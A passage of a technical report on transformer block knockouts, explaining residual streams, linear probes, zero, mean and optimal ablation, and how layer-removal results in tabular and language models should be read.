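# Single-block knockouts in transformers, and what frozen and retrained probes show about them

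## Transformer blocks, the residual stream and linear probes

A transformer is a neural network that passes a set of vectors through a stack of similar units, called blocks, and turns the final vectors into a prediction. To find out what one block contributes, researchers often run a knockout, in which they switch off that block in the trained network and change nothing else. They then measure how much worse the predictions get, which is easier than interpreting the result.

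Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, switched off one early block of TabICLv2, a network that predicts missing labels in a table, and its accuracy collapsed. The information that the later blocks needed may have been gone, or it may still have been there in a form those blocks could not use, since training had fitted their weights to the vectors of the intact network. In the same way, a spreadsheet formula that reads column C fails when someone moves the data to column D, even though the sheet still holds every number. The fall in accuracy alone cannot show whether the block is a source of information or something closer to a formatting step.

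One proposed way to tell the two apart uses small classifiers, called probes, that predict the labels from the network's internal vectors. To follow the argument, readers need some knowledge of what a block does to those vectors.

### What a block computes

A network's activations are its internal vectors. A language model keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a tabular model keeps one for each cell or row of the table. This report uses "position" to mean a token, cell or row. A block normally has an attention step followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network).

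Attention moves information between positions, and each attention step has several heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position it can attend to. A softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one, and the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes queries, keys and values as products of the activations with fixed matrices, and the output of the attention step as the sum of the heads' outputs.

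The MLP works on one position at a time:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

Here g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each column of W_in picks out one direction in activation space, and the matching hidden unit responds to how far x extends in that direction. The matrices in attention work the same way. These directions are fixed once training ends, so if a quantity moves to a direction that none of the later matrices pick out, it has no effect on what they compute, even though the information is still present. A layer's coordinate frame for a quantity consists of the directions, offset and scale in which the layer encodes it.

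Normalisation keeps the size of the vectors under control. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalised the output of each step, whereas modern ones normalise the input ("pre-norm"). Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, removing one large component changes the scale at which a pre-norm block receives all the others.

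### The residual stream

A block adds its output to the vector that came in. Write h(l) for the activations entering block l and f_l for everything the block computes from them, normalisation included. The residual update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

In an ordinary block f_l has two parts, because the MLP works on the sum of the incoming vector and the attention output. The running total h is the residual stream. Applying the update through all L blocks gives

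h(L) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + … + f_(L−1)(h(L−1))

The original input is a separate term in this sum. Ferrando and colleagues call the route from input to output that bypasses every block the "direct path". A similar route bypasses each individual block, so if block k contributes nothing, the state passes through unchanged and h(k+1) = h(k).

Skipping a block leaves everything already in the residual stream at that point intact. The only information lost is what the block would have added, such as information its attention heads would have copied from other positions or a combination its MLP would have computed. Later blocks may compensate for the loss.

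The bypass preserves content at the point of the knockout, but every later f_l receives a different input and so produces a different output. A knockout near the bottom of the stack can therefore alter every subsequent term in the sum. Even in an intact network, addition does not guarantee that content survives, because a block can cancel something in the stream by writing its negative. The equation also assumes that the vectors keep their number and length from one block to the next, which is not true everywhere in TabICLv2.

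### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen label from the activations of one layer of a network, while the network's weights stay fixed. For each class c, the probe computes a score, W_c · h + b_c, where h is the activation vector, and picks the class with the highest score. For a numerical target, the probe is a linear regression instead.

The experimenter fits the probe's weights on one set of examples and scores the probe on another. This matters a lot when datasets are small. The smallest tables that Biloš and colleagues use have 150 rows. For one of these, the iris flower data, their splits leave 96 rows for fitting, while TabPFNv2, one of their models, has activation vectors with 192 entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the fitting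 set would then give almost no information about the activations.

Their probe is a logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, fitted separately for every dataset, layer and random seed. They describe the scoring set in two ways. In the main text, they fit the probe on the table's labelled rows and score it on the unlabelled ones, but in the appendix they use an 80/20 split within the labelled rows. The difference could matter because the network receives the label of every labelled row as part of its input, so a probe scored on those rows, unlike one scored on unlabelled rows, might succeed by picking up the supplied label.

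A high probe score shows that a linear rule can recover the label at that layer, but not that the network uses the label or would use the same rule. If the score is low, the label may still be present in a form that no linear rule can recover.

### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Changes in accuracy are usually given in percentage points (pp). A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is 20 pp, or 25% of the starting value.

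How bad such a drop in accuracy is depends on what a predictor could score while ignoring its input. Uniform guessing among K classes is right 1/K of the time on average, however common each class is. Always predicting the most common class does at least as well, and often much better. For example, if there are two classes and one contains 90% of the rows, always predicting that class scores 0.90, while uniform guessing averages 0.50. The score from always predicting the most common class is called the majority baseline. It is the stricter standard for a probe, which can learn to predict that class from its offset terms alone.

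Biloš and colleagues use the majority baseline as their "chance" level. It averages about 0.50 across their 49 classification datasets, which have between two and ten classes. Uniform guessing would average only about 0.35, based on the class counts they list. A mean probe accuracy of 0.42 would beat uniform guessing but fall below the majority baseline, which ignores the activations entirely. They also compare probe accuracy with the whole model's accuracy on the same data, which indicates how much of the model's performance is already linearly recoverable at a given layer.

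For numerical targets the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than predicting the mean every time. On new data the score can be negative, and a constant offset in the predictions can make it very negative. For example, if every prediction is too high by exactly two standard deviations of the target, R-squared is −3, although subtracting one constant would bring it to 1.

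Studies of language models often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Lower is better. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 50 candidates, including the right one, has a perplexity of 50. Perplexity has no upper limit, and a few tokens with probabilities close to zero can raise it enormously. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a "collapse" in accuracy is hard to compare with a "collapse" in perplexity.

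### The tabular models

Most of the evidence on paired probes comes from three tabular foundation models. Each takes a table of labelled context rows and unlabelled query rows, and returns predictions for the query rows. *MITRA* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single pass through the network with no change to its weights. "In-context learning" (ICL) here means that the model has to infer the task from the labelled rows.

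| Model | One vector for each | Blocks | Vector length | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | cell | 12 | 192 | 7.24 million |
| Mitra | cell, plus a label slot in each row | 12 | 512 | 75.67 million |
| TabICLv2 | cell, later row | 3 column-embedding, 3 row, 12 ICL | 128, later 512 | 27.55 million |

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFNv2 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. TabPFNv2 and Mitra have broadly similar designs, with blocks that contain two kinds of attention. One mixes information across rows within a column, and the other mixes it across columns within a row. Mitra keeps each row's label in a separate slot and has no built-in marker of column order. Biloš and colleagues test two released versions of Mitra, v1 and v1.1, which have the same 12-block structure but different training data.

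TabICLv2 processes a table in three stages (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *TabICLv2*). First, three column-embedding blocks, which Biloš and colleagues number ColEmb-0, ColEmb-1 and ColEmb-2, process each column separately. In each block, 128 learned vectors gather information from the whole column and then pass it back to the individual cells. Next, a three-layer row transformer adds four learned tokens to each row, which collect information from the row's cells, and joins their outputs into a single vector. Finally, twelve ICL blocks process these row vectors, with query rows attending only to context rows. For a table with 120 context rows, one query row and four features, the ICL blocks process 121 vectors. TabPFNv2 makes three preprocessed copies of the features and carries 1,452 vectors through its whole stack for the same table.

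Qu and colleagues, who designed the model, place the compression in the row transformer, while Biloš and colleagues place it in ColEmb-2. The designers' account is more reliable. On that account, switching off ColEmb-2 removes the last round of mixing within columns, and the compression step then runs on input unlike what it was trained on. The residual bypass also ends at the compression step, because the model passes on only the four extra tokens and drops the cell vectors.

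The papers also differ on where labels enter the model. Biloš and colleagues describe them as entering just before the first ICL block. In Qu and colleagues' design, the model adds a label embedding to every cell of the context rows at the start, and combines the row vectors with label embeddings again before the ICL stage. The early blocks of TabICLv2 therefore already have access to the context labels, so it matters more for this model which rows a probe is scored on.

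### Where the word "knockout" comes from

The term "knockout" comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and watch what changes in the organism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed attention heads from transformers one at a time by setting each head's contribution to the residual stream to zero. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, calls this "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout. A single head is a much smaller part of a transformer than a whole block.

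The analogy with gene knockouts is loose. An animal that lacks a gene from conception may compensate as it develops, but when a block is removed from a trained network, the remaining weights don't change and are still fitted to work with that block. Information may therefore still be present in the network but unreadable, and a fall in accuracy cannot rule this out.

Biloš and colleagues (May 2026) pair block knockouts with two probes. They fit the frozen probe on the intact network and then leave it unchanged, much like the later blocks. They refit the retrained probe on the altered activations.

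## What a block knockout removes and what it disturbs

Researchers use the word "knockout" for several different operations. To tell them apart, it helps to write an ordinary block as two additions to the residual stream:

u = h(l) + Attn(h(l))

h(l+1) = u + MLP(u)

Attn and MLP each include their own normalisation. In TabPFNv2 and Mitra, Attn covers both the mixing across rows and the mixing across columns.

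### The operations

Skipping the whole block sets h(l+1) = h(l), which removes both additions.

Zeroing only the MLP, in practice by setting its output matrix W_out to zero, gives h(l+1) = h(l) + Attn(h(l)). This removes less than a skip does because attention still moves information between positions. Zeroing only the attention step gives h(l+1) = h(l) + MLP(h(l)). The MLP still runs, but its output changes too because its input lacks the attention output.

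Making attention uniform replaces every attention weight with 1/N, where N is the number of positions attended to. Each head then outputs the plain average of the value vectors. In a tabular model, every query row receives the same average over the context rows, so the block can no longer give more weight to context rows that resemble the query. The average may still reflect how common each class is. When Biloš and colleagues did this to block 9 of TabPFNv2, accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488, close to the majority baseline, which is roughly what an equal-weight vote over the context labels would score.

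A researcher can also replace the block's output with a fixed vector c, so that h(l+1) = h(l) + c. In mean ablation, c is the block's average output over a dataset. In optimal ablation, c is the constant that harms the model's performance least. Skipping the block is the special case c = 0.

Biloš and colleagues apply different operations to different models:

| Model | Part switched off | Operation | What still runs in that part of the network |
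|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | MLP of one block | Output set to zero | Both kinds of attention |
| TabPFNv2 | Row attention in block 9 | Weights made uniform | Column attention, MLP, averaging over rows |
| Mitra | One whole block | Output replaced by input | Nothing |
| Mitra | Row or column attention in every block | Output set to zero | The other kind of attention, MLPs |
| TabICLv2 | One column-embedding block | "Zeroing" | Unclear |
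| TabICLv2 | One row-transformer layer | Skip | Nothing |
| TabICLv2 | One ICL block | Whole block zeroed, MLP zeroed, or attention made uniform | Depends on the operation |

The entry for the column-embedding blocks is unclear because "zeroing" could mean either removing what the block adds, which is a skip, or setting the block's output vectors to zero, which would also erase the residual stream. If ColEmb-2 had output only zeros, all rows would have been identical from then on, and no probe could have beaten the majority baseline of about 0.50. A probe refitted after this knockout scored 0.752, so some of the signal must have remained.

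Biloš and colleagues also describe their TabPFNv2 knockout inconsistently. In the main text, they say the frozen-probe experiment skips the MLP of block 0, but in the appendix table they label the same results "zeroing block 0". If they removed only the MLP, block 0 still mixed information across rows and columns, so it is less surprising that class information survived.

Two of their reports on MLP knockouts in TabPFNv2 conflict. One table gives a loss of 48.1 pp for block 0 but less than 3 pp for seven of the other eleven blocks. Another gives a single result for "any block", a fall from 0.874 to 0.415. The accompanying text says that the smaller losses come from a probe at layer 9. This does not account for the difference, because the first table also lists losses for blocks 10 and 11, which run after layer 9 and cannot affect a probe there. The block-by-block table is more informative,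 but what it measures is uncertain.

Biloš and colleagues conclude that one early block plays the same role in all three models, but they removed an MLP from TabPFNv2, a whole block from Mitra and a column-embedding block from TabICLv2. The sizes of the three drops are therefore not comparable.

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) explicitly warn about this. They study language models that combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that mixes information along the text using less computation. Each layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B has only one of the two mechanisms, so they skip the entire layer, including its MLP. Every block of Falcon-H1-0.5B runs both side by side, so they can zero one and leave the other and the MLP in place. Removing the non-attention mechanism throughout the network raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337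 in Qwen and from 5.6 to 295 in Falcon. Some of that gap presumably comes from the 18 MLPs that only Qwen lost.

### How a skip spreads through later blocks

Language models trained on protein sequences provide a clean account of what follows a skip. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, skip layer s by setting

h̄(s+1) = h̄(s)

where the bar marks the altered run, and then run the remaining layers as usual. Layer s+1 now receives h(s), although training fitted its weights to h(s+1).

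The error at any later point is e(l) = h̄(l) − h(l). Immediately after the skip it is just the missing update, e(s+1) = −f_s(h(s)). Each later block passes this error along the residual stream and also computes a different update of its own:

e(l+1) = e(l) + [f_l(h(l) + e(l)) − f_l(h(l))]

Adding these up to the end of the network gives

e(L) = −f_s(h(s)) + Σ [f_l(h̄(l)) − f_l(h(l))], summed over all blocks l after s

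Knocking out a block removes its update and also changes the outputs of later blocks. Those changes can partly compensate for the missing update or make the result much worse. A fall in accuracy therefore reflects both the missing update and the changes in later blocks.

Siji and colleagues designed their experiment to measure only the disturbance. They skip a layer at some positions in the sequence and measure the effect at others. The layer's output is still present at the measured positions, so any change there must have come through attention in a later layer. For models that process the sequence from left to right, they skip the layer up to a random position and measure after it. For models that fill in hidden tokens, they hide 15% of the sequence, skip the layer at a random subset of hidden and visible positions, and measure at the remaining hidden ones.

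In most of the seven model families studied, skipping an early or middle layer changed later activations far more than skipping a late one. The reported figures are the largest changes over all positions and 40 proteins, so they describe the worst case, which may be far from typical. A large change also doesn't show that information was lost, since moving every vector by the same amount could produce one too.

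The idea that a deletion creates a mismatch is older. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, wrote out what happens when someone deletes layer l−1 from a language model:

h(l+1) = h(l−1) + f_l(h(l−1))

They expected this to be very damaging in general, because layer l now receives the wrong input. The exception is when layer l−1 barely changes the residual stream, so that h(l) ≈ h(l−1) and layer l receives almost the same input as before. They also expected deletions near the input to do more harm, since more layers follow.

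To test this, they deleted runs of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, then briefly fine-tuned the shortened models to repair the mismatch. The Llama-2 models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held steady until about half the layers were gone, then dropped to the level of random guessing. The Qwen models' scores dropped when about 20% of the layers were gone. Fine-tuning brought the loss on next-token prediction most of the way back to its original level.

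Recovery after fine-tuning is compatible with two explanations. Most of the damage may have been mismatch, with little lost, or the remaining layers may have learned to do some of what the deleted ones did. The second is possible because fine-tuning changes the weights, and Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned on 164 or 328 million tokens of text.

Deleting a layer can also do serious harm even if the layer makes only a small update. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested Block Influence, a score that ranks layers by how much they change the activations. Removing the three lowest-scoring layers from Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 8.31 to 48.98, whereas removing three random layers raised it only to 11.66. The lowest-scoring layers were 2, 3 and 5, which fits the expectation that early deletions do more harm. A change that is small relative to the whole activation vector can still have a large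 effect if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

Garcia also found that deleting layers together does more damage than their separate effects would predict. In GPT-2-Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%, compared with about 18% if the separate increases had compounded.

### A block that adds only a constant

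The damage from a knockout can be a poor measure of the information the block carried. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that holds the label, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, with both labels equally common. One block adds 10 to this number for every input. The later part of the network receives 11 or 9, and has learned to answer "positive" if the value is above 10.

| | Value for a positive | Value for a negative | Accuracy of the later rule |
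|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| Block skipped | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Block's output replaced by the constant 10 | 11 | 9 | 100% |

Skipping the block reduces the network's accuracy to chance, because both values now fall below 10 and the network always outputs "negative". Yet the block's output was the same for every input, so it carried no information about the label. A threshold at 0 would still recover the label perfectly, so a retrained probe would succeed, while a frozen probe with a threshold of 10 would fail just as the network does. Adding the constant back repairs all the damage and requires no information about the particular input.

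Most real blocks presumably add a constant part and a part that varies with the input. If so, replacing the output with its mean restores the constant part, and the remaining harm is a better guide to what the varying part contributed.

Replacing an output with its mean can mislead too. Suppose the block also writes a second number z, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and the later rule compares the first number with 8 + 2z². In the intact network z² is always 1, so the threshold is always 10. Setting z to its mean of 0, which never occurs in the intact network, lowers the threshold to 8. Both 9 and 11 are above 8, so the network answers "positive" every time. Setting z to +1 for every input would have kept the label readable, though it carries no more information about the input than the mean does.

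### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson turn this reasoning into a general method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They separate two ways in which replacing a component's output can hurt. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may lead later parts of the network to treat the input as a different one, or may clash with the other activations and produce a combination that never arose in training. The missing 10 in the example above is a case of spoofing, because later blocks read zero as a value too.

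Write M(x) for the intact network's output on input x, and M(x; a) for its output when the chosen component is fixed at the value a. The average harm from using a is

g(a) = average over inputs x of Loss(M(x; a), M(x))

The loss compares the altered network's output with the intact network's, so it doesn't depend on the correct answer. In their language model experiments, Li and Janson measure it with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g.

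Zero ablation has harm g(0), and mean ablation has harm g(mean). Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from another, randomly chosen input, so its harm is an average of g over many values of a. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*), so no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm than g(a*). Any harm above that minimum, such as g(0) − g(a*) for zero ablation, must be spoofing, because neither 0 nor a* carries information about the particular input. g(a*) may also include some spoofing, since the component may have no neutral value.

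There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed.

They tested the method on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, with sentences in which one of two named people gives something away and the model has to name the other. They replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. A better constant would therefore have avoided almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

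The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method with a reference that replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context intact. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zeroing therefore exaggerates the importance of some components much more than others.

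These results cover single heads and MLPs on one narrow task, so the percentages may not carry over to whole blocks. In an experiment closer to a whole-block knockout, Li and Janson worked with the larger GPT-2-XL. At the last position in the text, they replaced the output of every attention step after a chosen layer with fitted constants. The loss fell below 0.01 when the replacement started from around layer 35. The late attention steps apparently brought very little information about the particular text to that position, although the MLPs were still running.

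A fitted constant can also do more than remove information. It does not depend on the individual input, but it can encode whatever is common to all the inputs used to fit it. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring out mechanisms that the intact network did not use for the task.

This could be a serious problem in tabular models. Biloš and colleagues zeroed row attention in every block of Mitra and tested it on balance-scale, a dataset with three classes. Accuracy fell from about 0.95 to 0.08, far below the majority baseline of about 0.46. The rarest class makes up roughly 8% of the rows, so the network was probably giving nearly every row that label. A constant fitted on this one table could raise accuracy to 0.46 just by pushing the answer towards a common class. The gap between 0.08 and 0.46 therefore reflects the network's default answer and is little evidence of how well row attention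 told individual rows apart. Optimal ablation of a tabular model could give quite different results depending on whether the constant is fitted on one table or across many.

### Different tests of the same layers

Whether a layer appears redundant depends on the type of intervention as well as the constant. Garcia compares several tests of redundancy. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's slot, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten layer doesn't run. Interchange swaps two layers, so both still run but in the opposite order. Deletion skips a layer. For replacement and interchange, Garcia measures the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original and modified networks. For replacement, he tests copying in both directions and takes the larger divergence.

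He then used each measure to choose which layers to delete from two language models of similar size, and recorded the rise in perplexity:

| Model | Layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | +10.2% | +48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | +45.4% | +116.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | +40.3% | +39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | +85.0% | +84.7% |

The choice of test made a large difference on Qwen, where the confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap. It made no difference on Llama, even though the interchange test selected layers 24 to 26 for a three-layer deletion and the replacement test selected layers 9 to 11. Garcia links this contrast to how well neighbouring layers can replace each other. In Llama, 27 of the 31 adjacent pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.05, while no pair in Qwen was below 0.10.

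The +10.2% for Qwen somewhat overstates how well interchange works, because it comes from a version that took all three layers from one cluster in the middle of the network. When Garcia used interchange to pick layers that were spread out, the rise was 15.3%, not much better than the 17.2% for a randomly chosen set. The gap between the two tests is therefore due more to the poor layers picked using replacement than to the good ones picked using interchange. On Llama, the rise for three random layers was 40.4%, about the same as for the layers picked using either test.

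The Qwen results also show why a failed substitution is weak evidence that a layer matters. Deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by only 2.5%, or less than 0.03 in average loss per token, yet copying a neighbour's weights into a slot changed the predictions by a divergence of at least 0.10 for every adjacent pair. Loss increase and divergence are different quantities, and Garcia measured them on different text, but the larger effect from copying makes sense in Li and Janson's terms. A layer with the wrong weights passes its own update on to later layers, while a skipped layer adds nothing.

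## When damage shows that a block is critical

Researchers usually call a block "critical" because knocking it out does a lot of damage. The word can mean at least four different things, and a single knockout is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

### Four meanings of "critical"

The most modest claim is that the intact network relies on the block, meaning that it needs the block's output to perform as well as it does. A large fall in performance is good evidence for this, but it doesn't show what the network needs the output for. Even a block that only adds the constant 10 can be critical in this sense.

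Calling a block irreplaceable is a stronger claim, because it means that no other component could do the block's job. A knockout shows only that the other blocks, with their weights fixed, did not immediately compensate for the loss. They might do so after some fine-tuning, or a much simpler component might work in the block's place.

Location is the claim that the computation that decides the answer happens inside the block. A knockout is very weak evidence for this, because the block may only supply something the computation needs, as a battery does for a calculator. Better evidence comes from a transplant, in which a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the block's output from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run now gives the first run's answer.

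Finally, a block may be critical only for one task, one measure of performance and one way of switching it off. Each knockout experiment covers a single combination of these.

| Claim | What a large fall shows | What a small fall shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The network needs something from the block | Little, since later blocks may compensate | Joint knockouts, several replacement values |
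| Irreplaceability | Other blocks did not take over with fixed weights | The network can manage without the block on this measure | Fine-tuning the rest, or fitting a simpler substitute |
| Location | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Transplants between inputs |
| Scope | A result for one task and measure | A result for one task and measure | Repeating the knockout on other tasks and measures |

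### Damage profiles of language models

Knocking out each layer in turn shows how much damage each removal does. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) tested 31 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B, which has a baseline perplexity of 5.47. For 21 of them, removing the layer alone raised perplexity by less than 0.5, so by this measure the network can do without any one of those layers. Removing layer 12 did the least damage, raising perplexity by 0.22, while removing layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic.

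The choice of measure matters even within a single model. Basu and colleagues compared two rules for choosing four layers to delete. Their own rule gave a perplexity of 7.92 and an average accuracy of 65.1% on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Block Influence gave a worse perplexity, 8.45, but a better accuracy, 68.2%. The accuracy gap is only suggestive because they used just 300 questions per benchmark, but a layer that looks dispensable for predicting text may still matter for answering questions.

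The effect of damage varies much more between layers in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026), damaging layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, from 22.6 to about 14,400, while damaging layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. Wietrzykowski calls layer 11 the "model brain" and layer 17 an "anti-layer" that makes the model worse.

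Neither label has much support. He replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights instead of skipping the layer, so a bad score may reflect a harmful substitute rather than the loss of the original. He also measured perplexity on only ten sentences, too few for a change of 0.6% to be meaningful. In a separate test, adding random noise to layer 11's weights raised perplexity to 4,323, compared with 58.7 for layer 10, which supports the view that layer 11 is unusually fragile. That fragility is evidence that the model relies on the layer, but it is little evidence of where the model does its "deep reasoning".

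The profile lists layers 0 and 29 as redundant, with a change of exactly 0.0%. Each has only one neighbour, so they were probably never altered for the profile. Adding noise to layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, which suggests that the layer is not redundant.

### Layers that matter for mathematics

Whether a block is critical can depend on the task, as work on mathematical reasoning shows most clearly. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed all the attention and MLP weights in one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each altered model on two sets of mathematics problems and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, cut mathematics scores by 60–80%. No single layer stood out on TriviaQA, where the largest drops were 10–30%.

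They repeated the experiment on versions of both models that developers had trained further, through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or imitation of a stronger model. The same layers remained critical, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights, although all the variants of a model share the same original training run.

Differences in format could explain part of the contrast between tasks. A mathematics answer takes many steps, and one error can make it wrong, whereas TriviaQA gives credit if the right name appears anywhere in the response. If a knockout lowered the accuracy of each step from 100% to 95%, a 20-step solution would be correct only 36% of the time, while a one-step answer would still be correct 95% of the time.

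An overlapping team tested this in a follow-up, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They gave models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still reduced accuracy substantially, and removing seven layers from Qwen reduced it from 96% to 37%. Long answers therefore can't account for all of the damage to mathematics.

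Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral-7B and tested them on word problems, programming and summarisation. Some removals caused sharp drops in mathematics and programming, while summarisation mostly held up. The depths at which these drops occurred differed between models. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote code with many more mismatched brackets.

They did not run these single removals on classification benchmarks, where the model only has to rank a few given answers. They compared classification with tasks that require writing an answer by deleting a quarter of the layers, then fine-tuning on the intact model's answers. One version of Llama kept 91% of its original score on classification but 62% on the writing tasks. This supports the view that classification is more robust, but it doesn't show how losing one particular layer affects either kind of task.

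Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. Their sample answers suggest a narrower conclusion, that removing layer 23 impairs Qwen's arithmetic but not its ability to set up a problem. Without that layer, Qwen correctly sets up a reading-speed problem as 120 divided by 0.4, then gives the result as 2,400 instead of 300. The researchers also found that the grouping of token vectors changes most around the critical layers, but this analysis used one long prompt per task and they present it as exploratory.

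In tabular models, the damage also depends on the task. Biloš and colleagues zeroed the last ICL block of TabICLv2 in both its classification and regression versions. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.863, but R-squared on the regression datasets fell from 0.805 to −1.16. That drop is not good evidence that the predictions no longer distinguish rows with high targets from rows with low ones, because a wrong offset alone can produce such a score.

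How a block is switched off can matter just as much. In the regression version, zeroing the first ICL block left R-squared at 0.731, whereas making its attention uniform reduced it to 0.029. Whether this block counts as critical therefore depends on which operation the researcher picks. Uniform attention leaves more of the block running but does far more harm, presumably because the block then passes on a misleading average instead of nothing. The result also varied widely between datasets.

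### Why early blocks matter so much

Removing a layer near the input often does severe damage. Layers 0 and 1 of LLaMA-2-7B are examples, and Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, also left the model unable to write coherent text. Such a model fails at mathematics too, but that isn't evidence that the removed layer does anything mathematical.

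The tabular model Mitra fits the pattern. Biloš and colleagues skipped one block at a time and measured accuracy on 49 datasets:

| Version | First block removed | Next most damaging block |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra v1 | −15.8 pp | at most −2 pp |
| Mitra v1.1 | −41.1 pp | −19.6 pp |

Knocking out the first block did the most damage on 31 of the 49 datasets for v1 and on 36 for v1.1. The paper also reports a drop of 1–3 pp for each of the other eleven blocks, but this cannot be right for v1.1, where knocking out the second block causes a drop of 19.6 pp.

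The two versions have the same architecture and are about equally accurate when intact, yet removing the first block harms v1.1 more than twice as much as v1. How much a network relies on its first block therefore depends on training as well as design. In Biloš and colleagues' own probes, accuracy after the first block is lower in v1.1 (0.430) than in v1 (0.576). This counts against their suggestion that v1.1 packs class structure into its early layers more aggressively.

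They say that the first block sets up a coordinate frame for the rest of the network. For Mitra, this claim rests on an analogy with TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, because they measured only accuracy after the knockout and fitted no probes to the altered activations. The Mitra result itself supports only the conclusion that the model relies on its first block.

Hybrid language models like those Borobia and colleagues studied provide a more informative case. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested two such families, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Most of their layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. Only the few layers with ordinary attention can look up earlier tokens directly. The task was to read eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and give the value for one of the keys. When Zeng and colleagues zeroed the linear-attention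 step of layer 0 and left everything else running, including that layer's MLP, accuracy fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.00 and 0.05 in the three models for which they report this test.

They then replaced the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B with a single linear map, fitted to turn the layers' original inputs into their original outputs. The map works on one position at a time, so it can't move information between tokens.

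| First three layers of Qwen3.5-9B | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 10.6 |
| Replaced by the linear map | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| Linear-attention steps zeroed | 0.00 | 1,059 |
| Removed completely | 0.00 | about 60,000 |

This is good evidence that, for retrieval, the early layers mainly put each token into a form that later layers can use, because a linear map can't add information about a token that wasn't already in its input vector. The layers were critical in the sense that the model relied on them, but a far simpler component could replace them. On ordinary text, the map undoes about five-sixths of the increase in average loss caused by removing the layers completely, but perplexity is still four times its normal level, so the layers also do something that the map can't.

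### Rival explanations for the early-block pattern

Early knockouts may do so much damage because an early layer "sets the frame", but the size of the layer's output could also explain it. Basu and colleagues found that layer 0 of GPT-2-small multiplies the squared length of the residual stream by 123, which makes the vectors about 11 times as long. The layer's output must then be at least 91% as long as the vector that layer 1 normally receives, so skipping the layer removes most of that vector, whatever the output encodes. Normalisation corrects the overall length before layer 1 reads the stream, but the updates from later layers will still be much larger than the vector that remains.

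Basu and colleagues propose a related account based on how errors spread. They measure

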